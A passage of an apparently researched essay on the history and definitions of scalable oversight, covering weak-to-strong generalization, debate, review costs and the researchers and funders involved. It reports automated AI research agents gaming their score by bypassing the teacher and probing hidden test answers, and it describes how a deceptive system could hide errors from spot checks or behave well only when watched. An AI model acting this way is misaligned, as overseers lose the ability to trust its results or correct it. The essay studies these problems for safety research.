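loss = (1 − α) × (loss against the teacher's label) + α × (loss against the student's own best guess)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the student gives "yes" a 90% chance, while the teacher's label is "no". With α at 0, enough training will change the student's answer to "no". With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the student gives "yes" a 75% chance, so its confidence falls but its answer stays "yes".

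The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It made small students slightly worse, perhaps because their own predictions weren't much better than the teacher's. It relies on a strong student usually being right when it disagrees with its teacher. If the student is wrong, the loss reinforces the mistake.

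### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Burns and colleagues admit two important differences between their experiment and people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make the results look too good.

The first difference is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, since they learn from human writing. A model trained on human judgements could learn to predict those judgements, mistakes included, instead of giving its own best answer. The students in the experiment had no such practice imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

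To test what happens when imitation is easy, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's opinion to every question, with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, which removed nearly all of the benefit. The test is extreme, because the student only had to copy the opinion given in the question.

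Human mistakes can be predictable, like those of the raters who misjudged the robot hand in the 2017 human-preferences experiment. A capable student model could learn to make the same mistakes.

The second difference is that the students may have already seen the answers in some form. People, who can do most of these tasks, wrote the pretraining text, and it probably included questions much like the tests' simple science questions. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge might never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to draw out.

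Burns and colleagues began testing this with image models. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for newer models that had learned from images without any labels. The newer models still recovered around half of the gap, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend entirely on having seen similar answers before. But recognizing objects in photographs is still easy for people.

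### From a better overseer to a better student

Debate and amplification are meant to improve the overseer's judgements before a model is trained on them. Weak-to-strong generalization assumes the judgements will be poor and depends on the student model learning what the overseer meant rather than exactly what it said. The research question becomes how a model behaves where its supervision is wrong or missing.

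Weak-to-strong training has an advantage over debate and amplification because it needs only labels that are somewhat better than chance. Those methods depend on the task's structure, for example on whether it can be split into parts or whether evaluating the work is easier than doing it. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. A developer could use debate to produce better labels and then rely on the student to improve on them.

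The disadvantage is that the overseer can't easily tell whether the method has worked. When a student disagrees with its supervisor, it may have understood the task better or learned something else entirely. Burns and colleagues could check because they had the correct answers. They suggest using signs that don't require correct answers, such as whether a model answers related questions consistently, but a model can be consistently wrong. In a debate, by contrast, the judge at least hears an argument for each side.

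*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student model trained to predict a quantity beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. Researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, so this result would be very useful wherever they had good reason to believe the assumptions. The paper also finds that the teacher's quality limits the student's, and that training too long on weak labels makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

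Burns and colleagues saw this happen. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that moment required correct labels. The cleaning robot's owner could get these labels from a few careful inspections, but a supervisor who can't judge the work couldn't get them that way.

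The approach also assumes that the student isn't trying to mislead anyone. Burns and colleagues say they expect pretrained models to be highly intelligent but to have no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to deceive their supervisors. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, mentions research in which strong students could deceive weak teachers on one objective to gain reward on another. Putting a model of intermediate size between them reduced the problem.

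### The weak labels of 2016

Much of this would have been familiar to researchers in 2016. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong learning as a special case of weakly supervised learning, or training on unreliable labels. Distant supervision, which the 2016 agenda suggested, also gives a learner unreliable labels, in its case produced by rough rules. The confidence loss is closely related to a 2004 technique for semi-supervised learning.

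In the semi-supervised problem that Amodei and colleagues defined, the agent sees the true reward on only a small share of its attempts. The student in a weak-to-strong experiment gets a label for every example, but each label is the teacher's guess, which may be wrong, and the student never sees the correct labels.

Burns and colleagues also describe easy-to-hard generalization, a version closer to the 2016 problem. The supervisor labels the easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabeled. Finn and colleagues' simulated cheetah faced much the same task in 2016, when its reward was observable for jumping a low wall but not a high one. Learning from only the easy examples is harder than learning from random inspections, which would include some hard ones.

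### Where surveys put it

Survey writers disagree about how weak-to-strong generalization relates to scalable oversight. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, treat them as related but separate topics. The February 2024 version of their survey has a section on each, both under learning from feedback. They present weak-to-strong generalization as an option for tasks where evaluating the work is no easier than doing it, which makes scalable oversight impossible.

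*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* instead presents weak-to-strong training as a promising way to achieve scalable oversight automatically. It counts amplification as an early example, with a person as the weak supervisor. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) list weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and evaluation as three separate key problems in aligning superhuman models.

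*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) reverses the relationship and describes scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization, in which the weak party provides the strong party's rewards. These differences affect counts of how often scalable oversight appears on the field's lists. A list with a heading for weak-to-strong generalization but none for scalable oversight would count under the 2024 automated-alignment survey's scheme, but not under Huang and colleagues'.

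### The automated researchers of 2026

Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, AI agents can work on weak-to-strong training without a person grading each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on it. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The Qwen models' main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

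Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's April announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

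Wen and colleagues tested only one of the agents' ideas at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the best and give its PGR on the small models as 0.78.

The method combines the strong model's own preference between each pair of answers with an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong on similar pairs. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher picks B and is right about such pairs 60% of the time. The combined chance for A is 61%, so the method overrides the teacher's label. If the strong model had given A only a 55% chance, the combined chance would be 45% and the method would keep the teacher's label. Sonnet 4's preferences were too slight to correct many labels.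 Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them might have helped.

The comparison with human researchers was also uneven. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and ran far more experiments. *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have won with the same number of experiments. That may be true, but running so many experiments cheaply is much of what makes the agents useful. Anthropic later compared agents with 28 experienced researchers on a different set of problems.

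Some agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each question, because that answer was usually right. In coding, agents could run the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

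This gave the researchers an oversight problem. They wanted training methods that would work on other models and tasks, but PGR on one dataset was only a proxy for that. They could still catch the cheating because they had the correct answers and could follow what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues say that checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, but they expect this to change if developers train such agents only for results.

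## Is it one problem or several under one name?

Researchers use "scalable oversight" for at least three difficulties:

- **Cost**: people could judge the work well, but not often enough or fast enough.
- **Skill**: the overseer can't judge the work well, even with care.
- **Deception**: the system works to mislead the overseer.

A supervisor can face any one of these problems without the others. The owner of the cleaning robot can judge its work but doesn't have time to check all of it, while an honest system might write proofs that nobody has the skill to follow.

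### The definitions in order

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising a system when the designer can evaluate its work, but doing so takes too much time or money to do often. The system may then extrapolate badly from the few evaluations it gets. The paper's section on safe exploration adds speed as an obstacle. A person could approve each risky action before a robot tries it, but there may be too many actions to check, or the robot may need to act too quickly for anyone to judge.

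Researchers already knew about the other two difficulties in 2016, but put them under other headings. Taylor and colleagues used "informed oversight" for the problem of overseeing work that is hard to judge. They also warned that a system has a natural incentive to hide defects in its objective if it knows its programmers would fix them. They listed the problem of removing incentives to deceive separately, as "averting instrumental incentives".

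*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), a practical guide to AI accidents, treats scalable oversight as one problem that changes as systems improve. Designers have limited resources for monitoring, and a system may act too fast or in ways too complex for people to understand. For AGI, Williams and Yampolskiy argue, scalable oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because people will no longer be able to tell whether the system is deceiving them. But human effort will probably still matter, since a company with a very capable system would still have to decide how much of its output to check.

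A year later, Bowman and colleagues defined the problem as supervising systems that may be more skilled than their supervisors. They wanted supervision that keeps working when models know things their supervisors don't or are "acting intentionally to mislead us". They cited the 2016 agenda for this goal, though that agenda assumed a designer who could evaluate the work.

Ji and colleagues attribute the problem to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to behaviour too complex to evaluate easily, such as long summaries of books or complicated code. Another survey from the same year, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), lists transparent intentions among the assumptions that scalable oversight depends on, and warns that oversight becomes difficult if a model can hide what it intends. Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, treat coping with such a model as part of scalable oversight.

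Later papers often cite the 2016 agenda for questions that aren't in it. Chua, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, cite it for the concern that supervision during training will stop being enough to keep language models safe as training continues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites it for the supervision of systems that may exceed people in speed, scale or expertise. Of these, only speed and scale fit the 2016 definition. Bodkin and colleagues credit the researchers who framed the problem, including those of 2016, with anticipating output beyond human comprehension, but a page or so later they define the 2016 problem by the cost of oversight.

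Researchers are also still working on the cost of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask how much human review a business needs before it can rely on an AI agent. Their method looks for the cheapest review policy that reaches a required level of reliability, then tests that policy on new cases. In their test case, agents read patient records and answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The review policy determines which answers go to a clinician.

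Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%, presumably because the second agent's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. Choosing which cases to review is close to the active version of the 2016 problem.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) combines the problems of time and skill, stating that supervision is hard to scale when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

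The table marks which difficulties are covered by each definition or the explanation directly accompanying it. It leaves out Chatrath and colleagues because their framework is a test for deploying agents, not a definition of scalable oversight. It also leaves out Chua and colleagues because their definition doesn't include a reason why supervision would stop being enough.

| Definition | Cost | Skill | Deception |
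|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | – | – |
| Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | – |
| *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | – |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | – |

Cost appears in five of the six definitions, including both from 2026. The sample is small, but it suggests that the newer question was added to the older one and didn't replace it.

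### Why more checking helps with cost but not with skill

Suppose several overseers judge the same piece of work. Each score is the true value, plus a systematic error b that they all share, plus a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. If the random errors are independent, the typical error of the average of n scores is:

error = √(b² + σ²/n)

When b is 0, the error is σ/√n, so four times as many scores halve it. Otherwise, the error shrinks towards the size of b but never falls below it. If σ is 10 points, the average of 100 unbiased scores is typically off by 1 point, and the average of 10,000 by 0.1. If b is 5 points, the errors are 5.1 and 5.0.

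For example, suppose a company is choosing between two versions of an AI system that writes engineering reports, but can check only 10% of the work. Each version has written 1,000 reports, and a reviewer reads a random 100 from each. A full and competent evaluation would give version A's reports an average of 70 out of 100 and version B's 65. Individual scores vary around the average by about 15 points, partly because the reports differ and partly because the reviewer is inconsistent.

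If the reviewer is competent, each average is typically off by 1.5 points, and the difference between the two averages by about 2.1. The true difference is 5 points, so the reviewer picks version A about 99% of the time. After checking 10% of the reports, reading the other 1,800 would add almost nothing.

Now suppose that version B's reports read smoothly but contain statistical mistakes the reviewer can't recognize. The reviewer scores them 10 points too high on average, so version B appears to deserve 75. With the same 10% sample, the reviewer picks the worse version about 99% of the time.

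| Reports checked from each version | Competent reviewer picks A | Reviewer who overrates B picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost always | Almost never |

More checking makes the second reviewer's decision worse, because it removes the luck that might have led to the right choice.

A reviewer who overrated two versions of a piece of work by 10 points each would still choose the better one, since the errors would cancel out. Errors do harm when they favour one kind of work over another. Training makes them more harmful, because a system rewarded by this reviewer will shift towards whatever the reviewer overrates. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* includes work on improving oversight despite systematic errors under scalable oversight.

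The 2016 problem also involved a biased signal, since visible dirt is a misleading guide to whether a room is clean. But the robot's owner could correct it with careful inspections. The company could make a similar correction if it had an expert who could rescore the 100 reports from version B. If the differences between the two sets of scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, the expert could estimate the reviewer's average error to within about 1.5 points. The expert would find that the reviewer's scores were about 10 points too high, and the company could subtract 10 from the reviewer's other scores. A skill problem therefore differs from a cost problem in whether anyone can supply sound judgements at a price the company can pay.

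Some methods for the newer problem still rely on such judgements. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, weaker overseers score how far each action proposed by a stronger agent departs from a cautious default. A number λ sets how much weight their concerns get. After each action, the method updates it:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here η controls the size of the change, and α is the rate of harm the user will accept. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so the long-run rate of harm settles at 5% or below.

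The paper proves that this works even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets, but the proof covers only the losses the method observes. If people noticed only half of the harmful actions, an observed rate of 5% could mean a true rate of about 10%. The overseers can be weak, but something still has to report accurately whether harm occurred. That may be easy when a program fails its tests, but it may be that nobody can judge whether a safety argument has a subtle flaw.

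### What deception adds

The expert in the example could measure the reviewer's bias because version B made the same kinds of mistake in every report. But a deceptive system could behave well wherever it expected a careful check. If version B put its mistakes only in reports the expert would never read, the expert would measure a bias of zero, while the reviewer's scores for those other reports could be 10 or more points too high.

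Random checks help as long as the expert can find the mistakes and the system can't tell which reports the expert will read. A deceptive system can hide mistakes where the expert lacks the time or skill to find them, so deception makes both of the other difficulties worse.

A system can also fool people without trying to. The simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object because training reinforced whatever the raters approved of. Adding white lines to the scene was enough to fix that. A system trying to mislead its raters might look for another trick once the lines were added. It might also behave well in experiments with known answers, which would undermine sandwiching as a test of whether oversight works.

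Even so, deception isn't only a problem of oversight. Developers might reduce it by training models that have no incentive to deceive, as Soares and Fallenstein wanted in 2014, but that would not reduce the shortages of time and skill.

### The case for a single problem

Each version can be described as the problem of getting a system to pursue the true objective when its supervisors have limited access to that objective. The robot's owner has limited access because careful inspections take hours, while a person judging an advanced proof has limited access because they don't understand the mathematics.

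Time can often make up for a lack of skill. A mathematician who has an hour with an unfamiliar proof may miss an error that a year of study would reveal. Bowman and colleagues relied on this in their story test. They wanted overseers who lacked knowledge that the model had, so they set a time limit that kept people from reading the whole story.

The error formula can express this too. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours to judge one kind of work, and its systematic error falls as it spends longer on each judgement. σ is again 15 points, and the biases in this table are invented.

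| Hours per judgement | Number of judgements | Bias | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 4.8 |

The team does best with 10 hours per judgement, because quicker judgements are too biased and very careful ones take so long that the team makes too few. On this view, time and skill are part of the same trade-off, and a better oversight method gets a smaller error from the same 1,000 hours.

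The online essay *scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative* makes a similar argument. It focuses on an AI that takes many actions, each of which people could eventually understand, but only by spending far too long on it. The essay argues that this case is more central to scalable oversight than the one people usually discuss, where actions are too subtle for people ever to understand. Good oversight techniques would let people judge the time-consuming actions much faster.

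Say a project has 100,000 hours of reviewer time for a million actions, or six minutes each. Reviewers could select an action that takes 40 hours to judge, but they could review only 2,500 like it. An action that takes 200,000 hours to judge would need more time than the whole project has. As the essay points out, for that action, having too little time is no different in practice from being unable to oversee it at all. According to the essay, the first case, where reviewers can judge some of the difficult actions but not all, will probably matter more in practice, partly because much of the risk will probably come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people.

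The essay also distinguishes having too few judgements from getting them too late. Hiring more reviewers can fix the first problem but often not the second. For example, no number of inspectors could tell a city today how its new transit system will perform in ten years.

The argument for a single problem is convincing where more time reduces the overseer's bias, and weaker where it doesn't. If the bias in the table were 10 points however long each judgement took, the team would have no trade-off to make and would need a different judge or method. And if "enough time" means unlimited time, the argument no longer distinguishes one kind of problem from another. Someone looking for an encrypted message in a picture could in principle try every possible key, but calling the difficulty a shortage of time wouldn't help them.

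### Would solving one version solve the other?

If researchers completely solved the 2016 problem, a system given accurate judgements on a small share of its attempts would learn as well as if people had judged every one. This would make training much cheaper wherever experts can still evaluate the work, as in the clinical reviews.

Even a perfect 2016 method wouldn't help an overseer who can't judge the work, because it is only meant to match the results of full supervision by the same overseer. In the example of the engineering reports, full supervision by the biased reviewer leads to version B, so the method would reach the same wrong answer with less effort.

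Better training would reduce the number of bad changes at the software company whose engineers couldn't keep up with AI-written code, but reviewers would still have to find the ones that remained. The 2016 agenda was mostly about teaching a system, whereas much of the oversight that agents need in 2026 is about deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

Suppose instead that researchers solved the skill problem by finding a form of debate that lets an ordinary person judge any piece of work correctly, even when one debater is trying to mislead them. If each debate took half an hour, judging a million training attempts would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for a year. The company would still have too few judgements, which is the 2016 problem.

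Defining a solution to exclude methods that resource-intensive, on the grounds that they aren't scalable, is reasonable, but it makes the 2016 problem part of the newer one by definition. The 2018 methods already address the two problems separately. Debate is meant to produce good judgements. A model that predicts the judge's verdicts is meant to extend a limited number of them to more cases, but better predictions don't make the verdicts themselves sounder.

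Cost and skill are best treated as two problems that often occur together, because solving one would not solve the other. Deception makes both harder, and is also partly a separate problem about AI systems' goals.

### What this means for stability

The claim that scalable oversight is the field's most stable problem therefore combines several claims. The question about cost has most consistently gone by the name "scalable oversight". Amodei and colleagues asked it about robots and game players, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* raises it about software agents ten years later. The question about skill is just as old, but Taylor and colleagues called it informed oversight when they published it in 2016. "Scalable oversight" has since come to cover both.

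So neither question disappeared. Ten of the thirteen lists mention scalable oversight in some form, but that count covers the whole family of problems, so it doesn't show that ten groups of researchers independently wanted an answer to the 2016 question. A list about systems that outperform experts and a list about the price of human labels can both count toward the ten without sharing a question.

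This kind of test would also divide other problems into several. Robustness has meant both coping with unfamiliar settings and resisting deliberate attacks. Ji and colleagues treat reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. But closing a loophole in a game's scoring rules wouldn't stop an agent from rewriting the score in the computer's memory.

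In every kind of reward hacking, a system gets a high score without producing the result its designers wanted. The definitions of scalable oversight have less in common. The 2016 definition covers a competent supervisor who has too little time, while the 2022 definition covers a supervisor who has plenty of time but too little understanding. Neither definition covers the other case. The question that "scalable oversight" refers to has therefore been less stable than the one "reward hacking" refers to, even though each of the main questions in scalable oversight has lasted.

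## Why did it survive when AI systems changed?

At least five factors could explain why researchers kept working on scalable oversight as AI systems shifted from game-playing programs to chatbots and agents. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The problem concerns an overseer and a system, whatever kind of system it is | Problems tied to one way of building AI fade, and the oversight problem also exists outside AI |
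| Each gain in capability moves more work beyond easy checking | Interest rises when systems outgrow the people who check them |
| The same people carried it from job to job | It fades where those people leave |
| Companies profit from better ways to grade AI output | The profitable parts get the most work, some of it from people with no interest in long-term risk |
| The name is loose enough to cover whatever came next | The heading lasts while the work under it changes |

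### A relation between overseer and system

Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that some of their problems made sense only in reinforcement learning. Scalable oversight was more complicated in reinforcement learning but not limited to it. The problem arises whenever a system does work that its overseer has trouble judging, so it applies to a coding agent as well as to a cleaning robot.

Safe exploration depends much more than scalable oversight on how a system learns, because it assumes the system learns by trying risky actions. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book. Language models start by learning from text, and safe exploration disappeared from the lists of research problems after these models became dominant.

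Side effects don't fit this explanation as well. Any system can have an objective that leaves out something important, yet agendas also stopped giving side effects their own heading. Being general may have helped scalable oversight last, but it wasn't enough to keep side effects, a problem from the same agenda, as a separate topic.

The oversight problem also exists outside AI. In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent, who often knows more about the work and may want something different. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that because people choose agents for their specialized knowledge, a principal "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

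The usual remedies, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), are monitoring and changing the agent's incentives through rewards or punishments. Suppose a contractor can save $1,000 by skipping part of a job, but loses $20,000 if the client finds out. The client inspects a share p of jobs, and an inspection reveals skipped work with probability d. Skipping the work doesn't pay if:

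p × d × $20,000 > $1,000

If inspections always reveal skipped work, the client needs to inspect only slightly more than 5% of jobs. If they reveal it one time in ten, the client has to inspect more than half. If they reveal it less than one time in twenty, inspecting every job isn't enough. A larger penalty would let the client inspect less, but no penalty works if inspections never reveal skipped work. Cost and skill therefore cause separate difficulties, as they do in AI.

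The comparison is inexact because a contractor has interests before the job starts, whereas developers shape an AI system's aims through training. They often train it with the same judgements they use to monitor it, so a mistaken judgement can do more harm.

Computer scientists have studied a similar relation since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover that may be lying. In a common illustration, the prover claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them in place at random, and asks the prover which happened. A prover who can't tell the balls apart has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row, so after 20 right answers the verifier can be confident that the colours differ without seeing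 them. Debate drew on this theory, so it isn't an independent discovery of the same relation.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in automated industrial plants. A company installs a computer because it controls the plant better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the computer is working properly. The computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. But if the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has "an impossible task".

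Bainbridge also pointed out that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and that operators lose their skills when they stop using them. Bainbridge argued that if people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if these are less efficient. Doubly-efficient debate similarly requires a model to write out an argument that people could check.

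Strauch's much later *Ironies of Automation*, which takes its title from Bainbridge's paper, describes the ironies as still unresolved. The problem can evidently last in a field unrelated to reward models or AI safety. That doesn't explain why AI safety researchers held on to this general problem more firmly than to side effects.

### Work that gets harder to check

If gains in capability renew the problem, interest should rise as systems surpass their overseers. The dates fit this reasonably well. Few general lists had a heading for scalable oversight between 2017 and 2021, but all five from 2023 onwards did, and by then chatbots were answering questions that many raters couldn't judge. The general form of the problem can't explain the increase, because it didn't change. But ChatGPT also brought money and new researchers into the field at about this time, so the timing is only weak evidence.

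In mathematics, rewarding models for reaching known answers worked so well that researchers soon ran out of difficult questions of that kind. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro scored at least 96.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, and describes problems that are hard to verify as the next frontier. Success on easily graded problems therefore left researchers with ones that take more work to grade, because someone has to check each step of the argument.

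Checking can become the main difficulty even if it gets no harder. Suppose a piece of work costs $500 to produce and $50 to check, so checking is 9% of the total cost. If AI cuts the production cost to $1, checking becomes 98% of the total. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating work falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They argue that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check those in seconds.

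Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, which companies automate first. This extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who never get the chance to acquire them.

But better models can also make checking easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but also became better critics. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language so that a program such as Lean can check every step. Greater capability therefore renews the problem only where the work becomes too hard for the available tools to check. That seems likely for open-ended work by agents because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes, such work often lacks steps with verifiable answers.

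### The same few people

Five researchers appear repeatedly in the history of scalable oversight. The table shows which of them co-wrote each of eight works that defined the problem or proposed and tested methods for it.

| Work | Christiano | Amodei | Irving | Leike | Bowman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 agenda | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
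| Debate, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Amplification, 2018 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Recursive reward modelling, 2018 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| The sandwiching experiment, 2022 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization, 2023 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | – | – | Yes | – | – |

Each work has at least one of the five as an author, and 14 of the 28 pairs of works share an author. A different selection of papers would probably show less overlap, but this much is striking for work spread over seven years and several employers.

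Dario Amodei went from Google Brain to OpenAI, and then co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, returned to the center in August 2026 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board a month later. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. Samuel Bowman came to Anthropic from New York University.

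Geoffrey Irving has worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist. In 2026 he and others founded Resolution, a nonprofit for research on the theory and practice of alignment. Jacob Pfau, another founder, came from the institute's alignment team. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about that team's plans, Pfau said the team's core problem was that existing methods for scalable oversight were inadequate.

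Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), its only funder so far. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Scalable oversight is one of five research areas Resolution hopes to cover, so it will get only part of the money. By comparison, Christiano's recommended grant for related work in 2016 was $50,000. The same grantmaker employed Ajeya Cotra when Cotra proposed sandwiching, so the funding has also come from a small group.

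*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) says that scalable oversight became popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted little interest from other AI researchers. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize risks from advanced AI.) The paper includes this claim as background and doesn't count researchers or papers to support it.

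Shared authors are a poor guide to which general lists gave scalable oversight a heading. Two of the 2016 agenda's co-authors worked on the 2021 list and Leike worked on the 2017 grid games, but neither list had one. The lists by Ji and colleagues (2023) and Anwar and colleagues (2024) both gave it a heading, though neither shares an author with the 2016 agenda. Ji and colleagues do, however, cite the 2016 agenda for the term and Leike's 2018 work for ways to approach it.

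The evidence from departures is also mixed. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before the problem returned to the lists. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, began a four-year "superalignment" project there on how to align systems far more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Arb Research, found no named successor to the project, though OpenAI had a team for "safety oversight". OpenAI's largest commitment to the problem, at least, seems to have depended on particular people.

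New researchers elsewhere took up scalable oversight. The same survey estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time staff were working on weak-to-strong generalization, and none of the three researchers it names is in the table above. Two of the three led *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study that models how the chance of successful oversight changes with the abilities of the overseer and the system.

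### Grading for profit

A company that trains a chatbot needs to know which answers are better, even if its managers never think about superhuman AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* presents debate as a practical way to produce better reward labels when human labels are expensive and machine labels are unreliable.

Ren and colleagues report an argument that goes further. Once a system is better than the people who rate it, their ratings can no longer improve it much, so further improvement requires a better source of feedback. Scalable oversight would then be an ordinary part of product development that becomes necessary at a late stage. They list this among the intuitive arguments that they think researchers shouldn't rely on without measurements.

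Staff numbers support the commercial explanation. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models by adjusting their outputs, mostly on teams that train companies' chatbots, and that most of the industry funds this work. That is at least 25 times its estimate for weak-to-strong generalization. Both figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic.

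Profit explains the success of reward models better than it explains interest in debate. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols for superhuman oversight in production. A company might use them without announcing it, but RLHF became standard practice within a few years of the first experiments, while debate still has no documented production use after eight years.

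Commercial pressure can also work against oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), another legal paper, points out that supervision adds costs and can defeat the purpose of buying an agent that works on its own. Catalini and colleagues argue that a company can gain by deploying agents whose work nobody has verified, because other people bear much of the risk. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to want cheap grades for training than to pay people to check the finished work. This may partly explain why Bodkin and colleagues found no research on extending human review to large volumes of AI output.

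### A flexible name

The work that researchers call scalable oversight has changed. According to Ren and colleagues, by 2024 people increasingly used the term for feedback on a model's reasoning steps and for improving its mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* puts process reward models, which score each step of a solution, under the same heading as debate and recursive reward modelling. Engels and colleagues define scalable oversight without mentioning people, as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

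A flexible name is easier for a survey to include as a heading, which probably explains some of the problem's apparent stability since 2023, but it doesn't explain the years before that. If the name could cover almost anything, it should have been easy to keep, yet most general lists dropped it between 2017 and 2021. Google DeepMind later kept the question and renamed it "amplified oversight", rather than using the old name for other questions.

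### Who reached the question independently?

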